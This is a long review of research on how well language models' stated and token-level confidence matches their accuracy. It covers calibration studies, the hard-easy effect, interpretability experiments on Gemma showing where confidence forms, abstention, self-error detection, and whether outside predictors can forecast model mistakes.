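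The eleven models, all from 2024 and 2025, guessed about equally well but differed greatly in confidence. The five sold as reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer) had an average 54.2% chance of being right and stated an average confidence of 53.5%. The six ordinary chat models had a 52.8% chance and stated 66.5%. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 was the worst calibrated, with 79.8% confidence and a 53.0% chance of being right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence of 53.4% almost matched its 53.8% chance. Calibration evidently depends on more than how good a model's answers are. The two groups also differed in size and age, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

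Most models changed their confidence too little as the difficulty of the questions changed. With a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points but confidence rose by only 46, so the models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the *hard-easy effect*.

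Michael and colleagues measured how closely each model's confidence tracked difficulty by fitting a line to its overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. DeepSeek-R1's slope was 0.05. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, so it gave much the same confidence whether its answer had to be right to within one year or within twenty.

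The models may have seen the life tables in training, which would help their calibration here. More importantly for the dispute about the source of confidence, the difficulty of these questions is visible in the prompt, since a 20-year margin is easier than a one-year margin. DeepSeek-R1 could do well by using the age and the margin, without assessing its own guess. Its success is therefore consistent with the view that confidence follows features of the question.

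In Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), Charles Lovering and colleagues also used known probabilities, but they tested the probabilities that models gave to tokens. In a typical prompt, a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, Tommy reaches in blindly and takes one out, and the text stops just before its colour. A calibrated model would put about 50.3% on "red", but GPT-4o put 99.7% on it.

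The researchers scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, with 0 for a perfect match. Assigning probabilities at random gave an average distance of 0.27, and always putting all the probability on the more common colour gave 0.47. All six models did worse than random, scoring between 0.40 and 0.50. Some models' probabilities also changed with details that don't affect the odds. When a prompt listed purple before white, GPT-4o mini put nearly all its probability on purple, whatever the numbers. When white came first, it favoured the more common colour in 99 cases out of 100.

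A repeat with 10,000 new examples per model showed no clear improvement in newer models. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 always favoured the more common colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always favoured the first colour listed.

This test shows that a high token probability can reflect a settled choice of what to write, even when the prompt gives enough information to calculate the odds. It does not quite measure confidence in an answer, because if the question were which colour is more likely, GPT-5.2 would be right every time and its near-certainty would be justified.

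### What has changed since 2022

Kensho found that much of this concentration on a single option appears after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. OpenAI had reported a related effect in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model's token confidence was almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, with an ECE of 0.007, but the ECE was 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that large models were well calibrated on such questions, so the GPT-4 result suggested that post-training was making good calibration worse. An error of 7 points is still small compared with the errors on *Humanity's Last Exam*, which were measured on harder questions and used stated confidence.

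If post-training distorts token confidence, a researcher can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested this on questions about trivia, school science and common misconceptions, and found that stated confidence was often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. Claude-1's probabilities were at least as well calibrated as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but Claude-1 was worse than OpenAI's models at stating its confidence numerically.

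Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the confidence scores models stated were mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, as people's estimates often are. A model that uses only four or five values near the top of the scale can hardly separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Some later models give finer estimates, but the trend isn't steady. In the age-at-death study, 91.4% of the chat models' confidences were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure was 18%, about what one would expect if it didn't favour round numbers, since a fifth of whole percentages are multiples of five. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model from the same year, gave multiples of five 98.8% of the time and was still fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063. The later GPT-5.2 favoured 90, 95 and 100 on the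 academic test in *Rescaling confidence*. The choice of questions also matters, because age-at-death questions call for middling probabilities more often than academic ones do.

The GPT-4 comparison has also become harder to repeat. Kensho notes that OpenAI does not provide token probabilities to outsiders for many of its recent models, and provides them for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 only when reasoning is switched off. For many commercial models, outside researchers can therefore use only stated confidence and repeated sampling to check calibration.

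Hedging words are harder to score than numbers, and Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies such as "maybe" because they had not decided in advance how to score them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models seldom expressed doubt without being asked, even when they were wrong. When asked to express confidence in words, the models were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

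A missing hedge is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied error detection in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They put each question to a model in 30 wordings, with several instructions, one of which invited it to admit that it didn't know. They separated confident errors from questions on which the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Existing detection methods flagged the openly uncertain cases more often than the confident errors. Signals in the model's words worked best for the uncertain cases, while signals from its internal activations worked best for errors that persisted through every rewording, so persistent, confident errors are the hardest to catch for a user who can see only the words.

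### Where models are over- and underconfident

How well models' confidence matches their accuracy depends most on how difficult the questions are. Across six sets of questions, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and average accuracy of 79%. That nine-point gap combines errors in both directions, so an overall figure like this depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the small Llama 3.1 8B were consistently underconfident on school science and on reading passages from a US college admission test, where the models did very well.

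They were also overconfident when judging whether answers someone else had written in advance were true or false. About half of those answers were deliberate fabrications.

A model's calibration can vary with how confident it says it is. In *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), models rated their confidence on a short scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was slightly overconfident at ratings of 3, 4 and 5 but underconfident at lower ones. GLM-4-32B, a smaller model, was overconfident at almost every rating.

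Both patterns can arise if confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy. The model in the drug example gave 75% to easy and hard questions alike, so it was underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones, though it had no bias overall. Noise also makes some confidences too high and others too low, so answers with very high confidence tend to be right less often than stated, and those with very low confidence more often. Psychologists had already proposed this explanation for the hard-easy effect in people, and Michael and colleagues favour it for language models.

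However, noise in a model's confidence doesn't show what that confidence is based on. A model would show the hard-easy effect if it evaluated its answers imperfectly or if it had only a rough idea of how difficult each subject is. The effect is evidence against the view that models track their accuracy closely and, at least for the better models, against the view that they ignore difficulty altogether. On the age-at-death questions, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

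The differences between signals are less clear, partly because the way a researcher collects a signal can distort it. Michael and colleagues found similar ECEs for stated and token confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, though stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated and token confidence tended to be higher. But these models had written out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will almost certainly answer C, so its token confidence partly measures how likely it is to repeat the answer it has already written.

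*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test of short factual questions, measured both models' stated confidence and how often they gave the same answer in 100 attempts. Accuracy rose with stated confidence, though the match left "a lot of room to improve". For the repeated attempts, the researchers grouped answers by their text, not their meaning, so varied wording of the same answer lowers a model's apparent confidence. This can make the model look underconfident or hide some of its overconfidence.

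## The view that confidence comes from the model's evaluation of its own answer

One explanation of a model's confidence is that the model evaluates its own answer. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published the most detailed evidence for this view, from experiments in which they altered a model's activations and measured how its confidence changed. Two papers had already tested the idea in 2022.

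### Early evidence that models can judge answers

Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether a proposed answer was true, and the replies helped to separate right answers from wrong ones in trivia, story completion, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. Larger models did this better, and their ability to check answers seemed to improve faster with size than their ability to produce them. The models also judged an answer better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question. This last result has a simpler explanation than self-evaluation, since a model that sees "Canberra" in four out of five attempts can just rely on how often that answer appears.

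The prompt did not identify the answer as the model's own. P(True) therefore measures how well a model evaluates an answer, and another model might evaluate the same answer equally well.

Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), an estimate of whether the model can answer a question, on questions alone. It still rose when they added a relevant document to a trivia question or a helpful hint to a mathematics problem, and it responded appropriately to misleading hints. A table of past accuracies by subject could not respond to such evidence. However, a good hint makes a question easier for anyone, and the researchers warn that P(IK) might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether this particular model knows the answer.

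Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, looked for a similar ability in stated confidence. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples, each with a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence. They then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training questions, so it had to raise its confidence to stay calibrated. It raised its confidence, but not by enough. Its Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a constant forecast and 0.37 for its token confidence.

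On a second test, with multiplication and division, the trained confidence did no better than the constant forecast (0.155 against 0.153), and token confidence beat both with 0.104. The evidence for a general ability therefore comes mostly from the first test. Lin and colleagues also report that GPT-3 was not simply putting its token probabilities into words, and that simple cues such as the size of the numbers in the question could not explain its performance.

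Those checks leave a larger gap than they may seem to, because each training label was GPT-3's average accuracy on that type of question. In the paper's example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. The training therefore taught GPT-3 which types of question it tended to get wrong, not whether a particular answer was right. A model could learn this from the operation and format of the question, even if it ignored the size of the numbers. However, 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had most of the relevant information.

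### First-order and second-order accounts

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about confidence in people and animals. On a *first-order* account, confidence is a readout of the signal that produced the decision, which in a language model would be its token probabilities. On a *second-order* account, a separate computation evaluates the answer after it is chosen, and its result can conflict with the signal that produced the answer. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw drew this distinction in 2017.

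Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, compare generating an answer to recall in human memory, and evaluating it to recognition. A person may fail to recall an actor's name, guess, and then recognise that the guess is wrong. On this analogy, generation and evaluation use the same knowledge in different ways, so one can succeed where the other fails.

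A purely first-order model could detect some of its own errors, although the paper argues that it could not because it always gives the answer it assigns the highest probability. If that probability is only 30%, the model can still indicate that the answer is probably wrong, even though it ranks no other answer higher. Better evidence for a second-order process would be a model that reports low confidence in some answers it generated with high probability, particularly if those answers tend to be wrong.

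### Where confidence forms inside the model

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by the same group, looks for the evaluation inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers collected Gemma's short answers to trivia questions. They then showed it each question again with its answer, followed by a line break, a request to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale, and the word "Confidence" with a colon. They told it not to reason in writing.

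The line break comes after the question and the answer but before the request for a rating. Each token has its own set of activations, which the model updates in a series of layers (62 in Gemma). Through a mechanism called attention, a token can take in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the request. If the model evaluates every answer automatically, those activations could already contain the result, which the final colon could then retrieve. The line break should have no special role if the model works out its confidence only when asked.

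The researchers tested this by *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations. They averaged the activations for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in later layers, 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This order would be expected if confidence forms at the line break and then moves to the colon.

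Steering shows only that the line break can influence confidence. *Patching* comes closer to showing that it normally does. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, so Gemma no longer had information about what it had answered, and its confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token brought back none. The line break therefore carries enough information to recover part of the rating.

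To test whether the line break stores only the answer, which the model could evaluate later, the researchers swapped activations between questions. They took the line break's activations from a question where Gemma's confidence was low and inserted them into one where it was high, without changing the second question or its answer. Gemma's confidence dropped. The reverse swap raised it, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. The line break therefore holds something about confidence that transfers between questions, but it need not be an evaluation of the answer. The researchers matched the swapped questions for length but not for subject or difficulty, and a signal that the topic is obscure would transfer in the same way.

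Finally, they *blocked attention* between pairs of tokens, so that one could not take in information from the other. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and the answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, and blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%. This last effect came from earlier layers than the effect of blocking the colon from the line break, so the information seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

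With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens in between. Information about the answer also reaches the rating by routes other than the line break. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed, and 40% still changed when they restored access for the line break alone.

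These experiments are good evidence that Gemma begins to form its confidence before anyone asks for it. The results broadly held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, the line break again encoded the model's confidence, but overwriting it had no effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

### What the extra information is about

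The same paper then tested whether this confidence is just token probability in another form, using six measures of the answer's token probabilities: their average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the first answer token. Steering, patching and overwriting the activations there had no effect on stated confidence. If Gemma based its confidence on the signal that generated the answer, at least one of these interventions should have changed that confidence. Together, the two findings make a simple first-order account hard to defend for this task.

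But the additional 38% may not be information about whether the answer is right, because any consistent bias would count as variance beyond token probability. Suppose a model adds 20 points to its confidence whenever its answer is a famous person. Its activations would predict this addition perfectly and its token probabilities might not predict it at all, even though the addition could have nothing to do with correctness.

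Token probability separated Gemma's right and wrong answers slightly better than its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71. Stated confidence could still contain information about correctness that token probability lacks. Testing this would require predicting correctness from both signals together and checking whether stated confidence improved the prediction, which the variance analysis does not do.

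The interventions do not settle the matter either. The researchers built their steering pattern only from correct answers, so it captures the difference between confident and unconfident answers, not between right and wrong ones. The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where interventions at the line break worked best. Activations can contain information that the model never uses, as the researchers found at the token after the line break, so some of the 38% may not affect the rating.

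### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If a model's confidence is a real evaluation, the model might also use it to decide what to do. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. They first measured each model's confidence, and later gave it the same questions with a fifth option, not to answer. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69%, compared with 64% on the whole set.

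GPT-4o's earlier token confidence predicted its abstentions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia or a coarse summary of the question's meaning. When the researchers told the models to abstain below a certain confidence, the models abstained more often if the threshold was higher or if their confidence, measured beforehand, was lower. This pattern fits a model that compares its confidence with a threshold, and it is hard to explain by features of the question alone.

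The researchers then steered Gemma towards lower or higher confidence. Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The effect is very large, but the test is partly circular. The researchers built the steering pattern by contrasting cases where Gemma strongly favoured one of the real answers over abstaining with cases where it did so only weakly. Adding such a pattern should reduce abstention whether or not it represents a judgement that the answer is right.

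This steering took place just before the answer, where interventions had not changed stated confidence on the trivia questions. The difference probably comes from the format, because in a multiple-choice question the model has already read every option and can evaluate them before it picks one. Activations at that point explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, so the model can evaluate an answer before completing it.

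Stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers controlled for token confidence. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that a second-order evaluation contributes to the decision to abstain. But stated confidence was a poor predictor of whether the answers were right. The last column of the table gives the increase in pseudo-R² when stated confidence is added to token confidence and the question features. Pseudo-R² measures how well a set of predictors explains the choice to abstain.

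| Model | AUROC, token confidence | AUROC, stated confidence | Gain in predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.035 |

Gemma's stated confidence was barely better than chance at identifying its correct answers, yet it contributed the most to predicting when Gemma would abstain. Across the four models, the gain was larger where stated confidence was less informative about correctness, though four models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also trained a probe to predict from Gemma's activations whether its answer was correct. After they accounted for the two confidence measures, the probe's output did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

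A signal can be internal, partly independent of token probability and influential, yet carry little information about whether the answer is correct. It might instead reflect how committed the model is to its answer. The variance results alone are therefore not enough to show that the model evaluates correctness.

### Whether models can detect their own errors

Kumaran and colleagues' study of error detection provides better evidence. They had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. Gemma accepted most of its wrong answers, but it rejected 32% of them, compared with 2% of its right ones.

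Among the wrong answers, token probability barely predicted which ones Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.48 in one analysis and 0.53 in another. Stated confidence did much better, at 0.74 and 0.70. This comparison again concerns whether Gemma will reject an answer, not whether the answer is right, but combined with the rejection rates it also has a consequence for correctness.

If Gemma gave 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones with the same high token probability, it should reject about 32 of the wrong ones, because token probability made little difference to which wrong answers it rejected. It should reject very few of the right ones, since it rejected only 2% of right answers overall. Its verdict would therefore separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same token probability. This is the strongest support in these studies for the view that the model evaluates its answer,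 and it is the kind of evidence that the variance analysis lacked.

A more sophisticated first-order account could still be correct. Token probability in this analysis is an average over the tokens of the answer Gemma gave, and it does not show how the remaining probability was divided among other answers. If another answer was nearly as probable, that might be a better sign of error than the average. A model that tracked these alternatives could therefore predict whether its answer was correct better than token probability does, without separately evaluating the finished answer.

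Another experiment in the paper kept the questions fixed and changed the answers. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answers, then asked Gemma to judge them, presenting them as another candidate's. Gemma accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers from the right category, 11% of related but clearly wrong answers, and 2% of answers from an unrelated field. Its average confidence in the three kinds was 31%, 12% and 6%, respectively. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions.

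Question features cannot explain these differences, because the questions were the same, and answer length or wording seems unlikely to sort the answers so neatly by plausibility. The result is weaker evidence against a first-order account. Gemma could answer most of these questions correctly, so an implausible answer would also have had a low probability under its own predictions. The experiment shows that Gemma evaluates answers, but not that it uses a separate process to do so. It also suggests why Gemma's own errors are the hardest to detect, since they are the wrong answers that were most plausible under its own predictions.

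The line break also appears to play a part in these verdicts. When the researchers disguised the answer, Gemma lost almost all of its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. Overwriting the line break alone had no effect, so the activations there are sufficient for much of the error detection but not necessary. The last token of the answer carries overlapping information, and in some middle layers, overwriting both tokens impaired error detection more than overwriting the answer token alone.

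A probe on the activations at the line break could predict Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96. The paper takes this as a sign that the activations contain more information about accuracy than the model expresses. But the probe predicts only whether Gemma will accept an answer, so it would score just as well if Gemma's verdicts were inaccurate.

When Gemma got a second try, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When it replaced a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict helped to predict which replacements would succeed. A probe on the line break did somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61 for Gemma and 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These figures are modest, but the result is more telling because the probe is predicting whether the new answers are correct, not just how the model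 evaluates them.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether surface features could account for the verdicts. A simple classifier given the lengths of the question and answer and 200 measures of the words in them had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the probe on the line break. This rules out a crude version of the surface explanation, but not an observer that understands the text, because a classifier that only counts words cannot use the fact that Sydney is a large city and a common wrong answer to questions about Australia's capital.

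## The view that confidence can be learned from patterns visible from outside

A classifier that only counts words is a weak baseline. A stronger one would be an outside observer who understands the question and the answer, and who has studied thousands of the model's earlier answers after they were graded. If such an observer can predict the model's mistakes as well as the model can, good confidence estimates do not require information that only the model has.

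Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They point out that human forecasters improve by tracking how their predictions turn out, while a language model usually has no record of whether its earlier answers were correct. They also see no obvious reason why the network that produced an answer should be the best one to check it, since any other network can be given the same question and answer.

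### Predicting its own mistakes and another model's

To test this, Xiao and colleagues collected models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and had another model mark them against the answer key. They then trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size, on about 10,000 marked examples from each model. Each trained model replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model gets a question right, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "yes". Llama and Qwen each learned to predict their own results and the other's.

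In one version of the test, the predictors saw only the question. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. A predictor that always replied "yes" would have scored about the same, because Llama got 78.3% of MMLU questions right. The table gives AUROC, which doesn't reward that strategy, for both versions of the test, each with about 3,500 questions.

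| Predictor | Llama's results, question only | Qwen's results, question only | Llama's results, with response | Qwen's results, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.788 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.875 | 0.838 |

Given only the question, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both models. Averaging across the two models allows for Qwen's overall advantage. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions average 0.743, a difference that could be due to chance.

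When the predictors could also read the response, the cross-predictions did slightly better on average (0.830 against 0.813). Kumaran and colleagues found a possible reason, which is that Gemma accepted its own wrong answers far more often than GPT-4o's. Qwen's lead over Llama in judging Llama's answers also grew, from 0.006 to 0.087. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's knowledge, because it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and can compare its own answer with the response. Qwen's success is therefore evidence against privileged knowledge, but it doesn't support the view that confidence depends on surface patterns.

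Training might have hidden some of the original models' self-knowledge, so the researchers also compared five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best at judging every model's answers, including its own, but it judged its own least well (an AUROC of 0.794, against 0.819 to 0.844 for the others). Self-knowledge could still be hard to detect because models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) retested only the questions on which models' results differed and found a small self-advantage on factual questions.

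### One predictor for eight models

If one model's record helps predict another's mistakes, pooling the records makes sense. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The table compares this pooled predictor with one trained on a single model's record, and with stated confidence obtained by prompting alone.

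| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | Gemma 3 27B: ECE | Gemma 3 27B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.160 | 0.805 | 0.160 | 0.738 |
| Predictor trained on that model only | 0.017 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.811 |
| Predictor trained on eight models | 0.023 | 0.890 | 0.029 | 0.865 |

The gain in AUROC is better evidence for the outside view than the drop in ECE, because shifting the confidence scale up or down cannot raise AUROC. The drop in ECE is not very surprising, since a predictor trained on marked answers learns how often the model is right. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same answers would probably have removed much of its calibration error too.

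The pooled predictor had eight times as many examples as each single-model predictor, and part of its lead came from longer training. When both kinds trained until they stopped improving, the gap in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B narrowed from 0.033 to 0.018. But other models' records still helped. The pooled predictor was better at predicting Qwen3-8B than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own results (0.867 against 0.835).

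The pooled predictor, a model with 8 billion parameters that used only text and marks, also predicted Llama3-70B's mistakes much better than Llama's own P(True) did. P(True) is the probability Llama gives, when asked, to its answer being true. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.849, while P(True) had 0.584, barely above chance.

The pooled predictor had a much smaller advantage over Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model whose answers it had not been trained on. Its AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own P(True), and most of the improvement was in ECE, which fell from about 0.07 to 0.03. A good model can evidently rank its own answers almost as well as a trained predictor can, without being trained to do so.

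### What the predictor learns from

Xiao and colleagues trained further versions of the predictor that received less of the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled predictor had an AUROC of 0.781 with only the question, 0.852 with the letter of the chosen option added, and 0.890 with the full response. Since chance is 0.5, the question accounts for 72% of the predictor's advantage over chance, the letter for another 18%, and the rest of the response for 10%. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers added the information, because the response also gives clues about the question.

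The large share attributable to the question is good evidence for the outside view. A predictor can't evaluate an answer it hasn't seen, so it must be using something about the question, such as its subject or difficulty. Even this may require some knowledge, though. If Qwen3-8B can't answer a chemistry question, that is a reason to expect Llama to fail too.

The letter contains no hedges, and its length gives no information. A predictor could exploit a habit such as choosing A when guessing, but Xiao and colleagues think it mostly uses its own knowledge to judge whether the option is right. Their finding that the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847 when they removed the name of the model that had answered also supports this. If the predictor relied mainly on each model's particular weaknesses, the AUROC should have fallen further.

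Xiao and colleagues attribute the last step to phrasing, such as the difference between "4" and "I believe the answer is 4". But the full responses averaged 198 tokens, and some mathematical ones contained more than 1,000 tokens of working. The predictor could have checked that working or used its length as a sign of difficulty, so not all of the last 0.038 can count as evidence that wording matters. Length alone doesn't explain models' self-assessments either. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that on hard questions, models' ratings of their own confidence and effort still predicted correctness after controlling for prompt and response length.

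### Outside information need not be shallow

A teacher marking a geography exam uses only what is visible from outside, but she evaluates the answers. Another outside observer, who knows only that the pupil gets most geography questions right, would give "Sydney" and "Canberra" the same chance of being marked correct as the capital of Australia. Only this second observer relies on shallow information.

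The results for the pooled predictor do not rule out either kind. They show that an observer can predict correctness well without the model's activations, but this observer was itself a capable language model. It predicted better when it saw the chosen letter, which suggests that it behaved partly like the teacher.

An outside observer's accuracy also depends on the information it has. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested language models as judges of 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, where chance is 0.5, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. More capable judges did not make up for the missing document. The document counts as outside information because anyone could have read it, but the wording of the claims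 was a poor substitute for it. A judge trained on labelled claims might have learned more from the wording.

The pooled predictor stayed better calibrated on a new model than on a new set of questions. On answers from Phi-3-mini, a model missing from its training data, its ECE was only 0.017. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on trivia, its ECE rose to 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on trivia. Yet its AUROC on trivia was 0.896, about the same as the trivia predictor's 0.895, and recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data lowered its ECE to 0.031.

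The predictor could still rank trivia answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its confidence was no longer well calibrated. A table of accuracies by academic subject would not rank them this well. The predictor may have evaluated the answers using its own knowledge, or it may have used signs of error that occur in both kinds of response, such as hedging.

Even if a predictor could match a model's confidence using only features of the question, the model might arrive at its confidence differently.

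### How much the question gives away

Measuring the contribution of surface patterns separately requires a predictor with too little knowledge to evaluate answers. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, built one from sBERT, a small network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers representing its general meaning. sBERT has 22.7 million parameters, compared with 8 billion in Llama 3 8B, the model whose results they wanted to predict. It can recognise a question's subject and form but stores very few facts.

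Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on sBERT's numbers to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. They call its score the *Approximate Question-side Effect*, or AQE. They also trained a probe on Llama's activations, which it read just before Llama answered. These activations contain information about the question, $s_Q$, and may also contain information about the model, $s_M$, such as whether it has the fact it needs. If *A* is a measure of prediction such as AUROC, the model's contribution is roughly what remains after subtracting the AQE:

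$$A(s_M) \approx \underbrace{A(s_Q, s_M)}_{\text{probe on Llama}} - \underbrace{A(s_Q)}_{\text{AQE}}$$

Several shortcuts can raise the AQE. The simplest is the question's subject, or domain. If Llama is good at science and bad at history, a classifier can predict failure on every history question, including the ones about Abraham Lincoln that Llama would answer correctly. Question type is another shortcut, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time. On Mintaka, a set of varied factual questions, Llama got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those with numerical answers.

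Faulty labels can also give a classifier a shortcut. One question in ParaRel, another factual dataset, is about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work. The answer key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often with questions about people's fields of work, a classifier can score well by predicting "wrong" for all of them. Its score then reflects gaps in the answer key and doesn't measure what Llama knows.

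Seo and colleagues reduced these shortcuts where the datasets allowed it. They removed HotpotQA questions that ask for a yes or no or a choice between two given options, and they removed Mintaka's yes-or-no and numerical questions. For Mintaka, ParaRel and Explain (a set of requests to explain a person or thing), they trained and tested on different domains. The table gives the AUROC before and after these changes.

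| Dataset | Question alone | Probe on Llama | Question alone, fewer shortcuts | Probe on Llama, fewer shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.554 | 0.732 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.619 | 0.686 |

On the original datasets, the question alone accounts for 84% of the probe's advantage over chance on ParaRel, 66% on HotpotQA, 62% on Mintaka and 56% on Explain. The paper also gives a lower AQE for HotpotQA, 0.684, which would make its share 60%. Two further datasets, HaluEval and SimpleQuestions, had AQEs of about 0.68. If a probe reached an AUROC of 0.8 on such data, calling the result self-knowledge would credit Llama with much that sBERT could do.

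The probe's scores fell when there were fewer shortcuts (by 0.185 on ParaRel), so the probe had been using shortcuts too. But it still did better than the question alone on all four datasets. The question's share fell to 23% on HotpotQA but rose to 64% on Explain.

### Whether the two contributions add up

The subtraction is valid only if the AUROC gains from information about the question and information about the model add up, and AUROC gains do not add this way. If each kind of information alone gave an AUROC of 0.8, which is 0.3 above chance, adding the two gains would give 1.1, but AUROC cannot exceed 1. The remainder is better understood as the improvement from adding the model's activations to the information in the question.

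That improvement can understate what the activations contain. Suppose Llama has stored nothing about an obscure chemist, and questions about obscure chemists usually go wrong. The activations and the question then predict the same failure, but the subtraction treats all of it as predicted by the question alone. This may be why the remainder on ParaRel rose from 0.062 to 0.128 when the test moved to new domains. Seo and colleagues suggest instead that the probe relied more on information about the model once the shortcuts were weaker.

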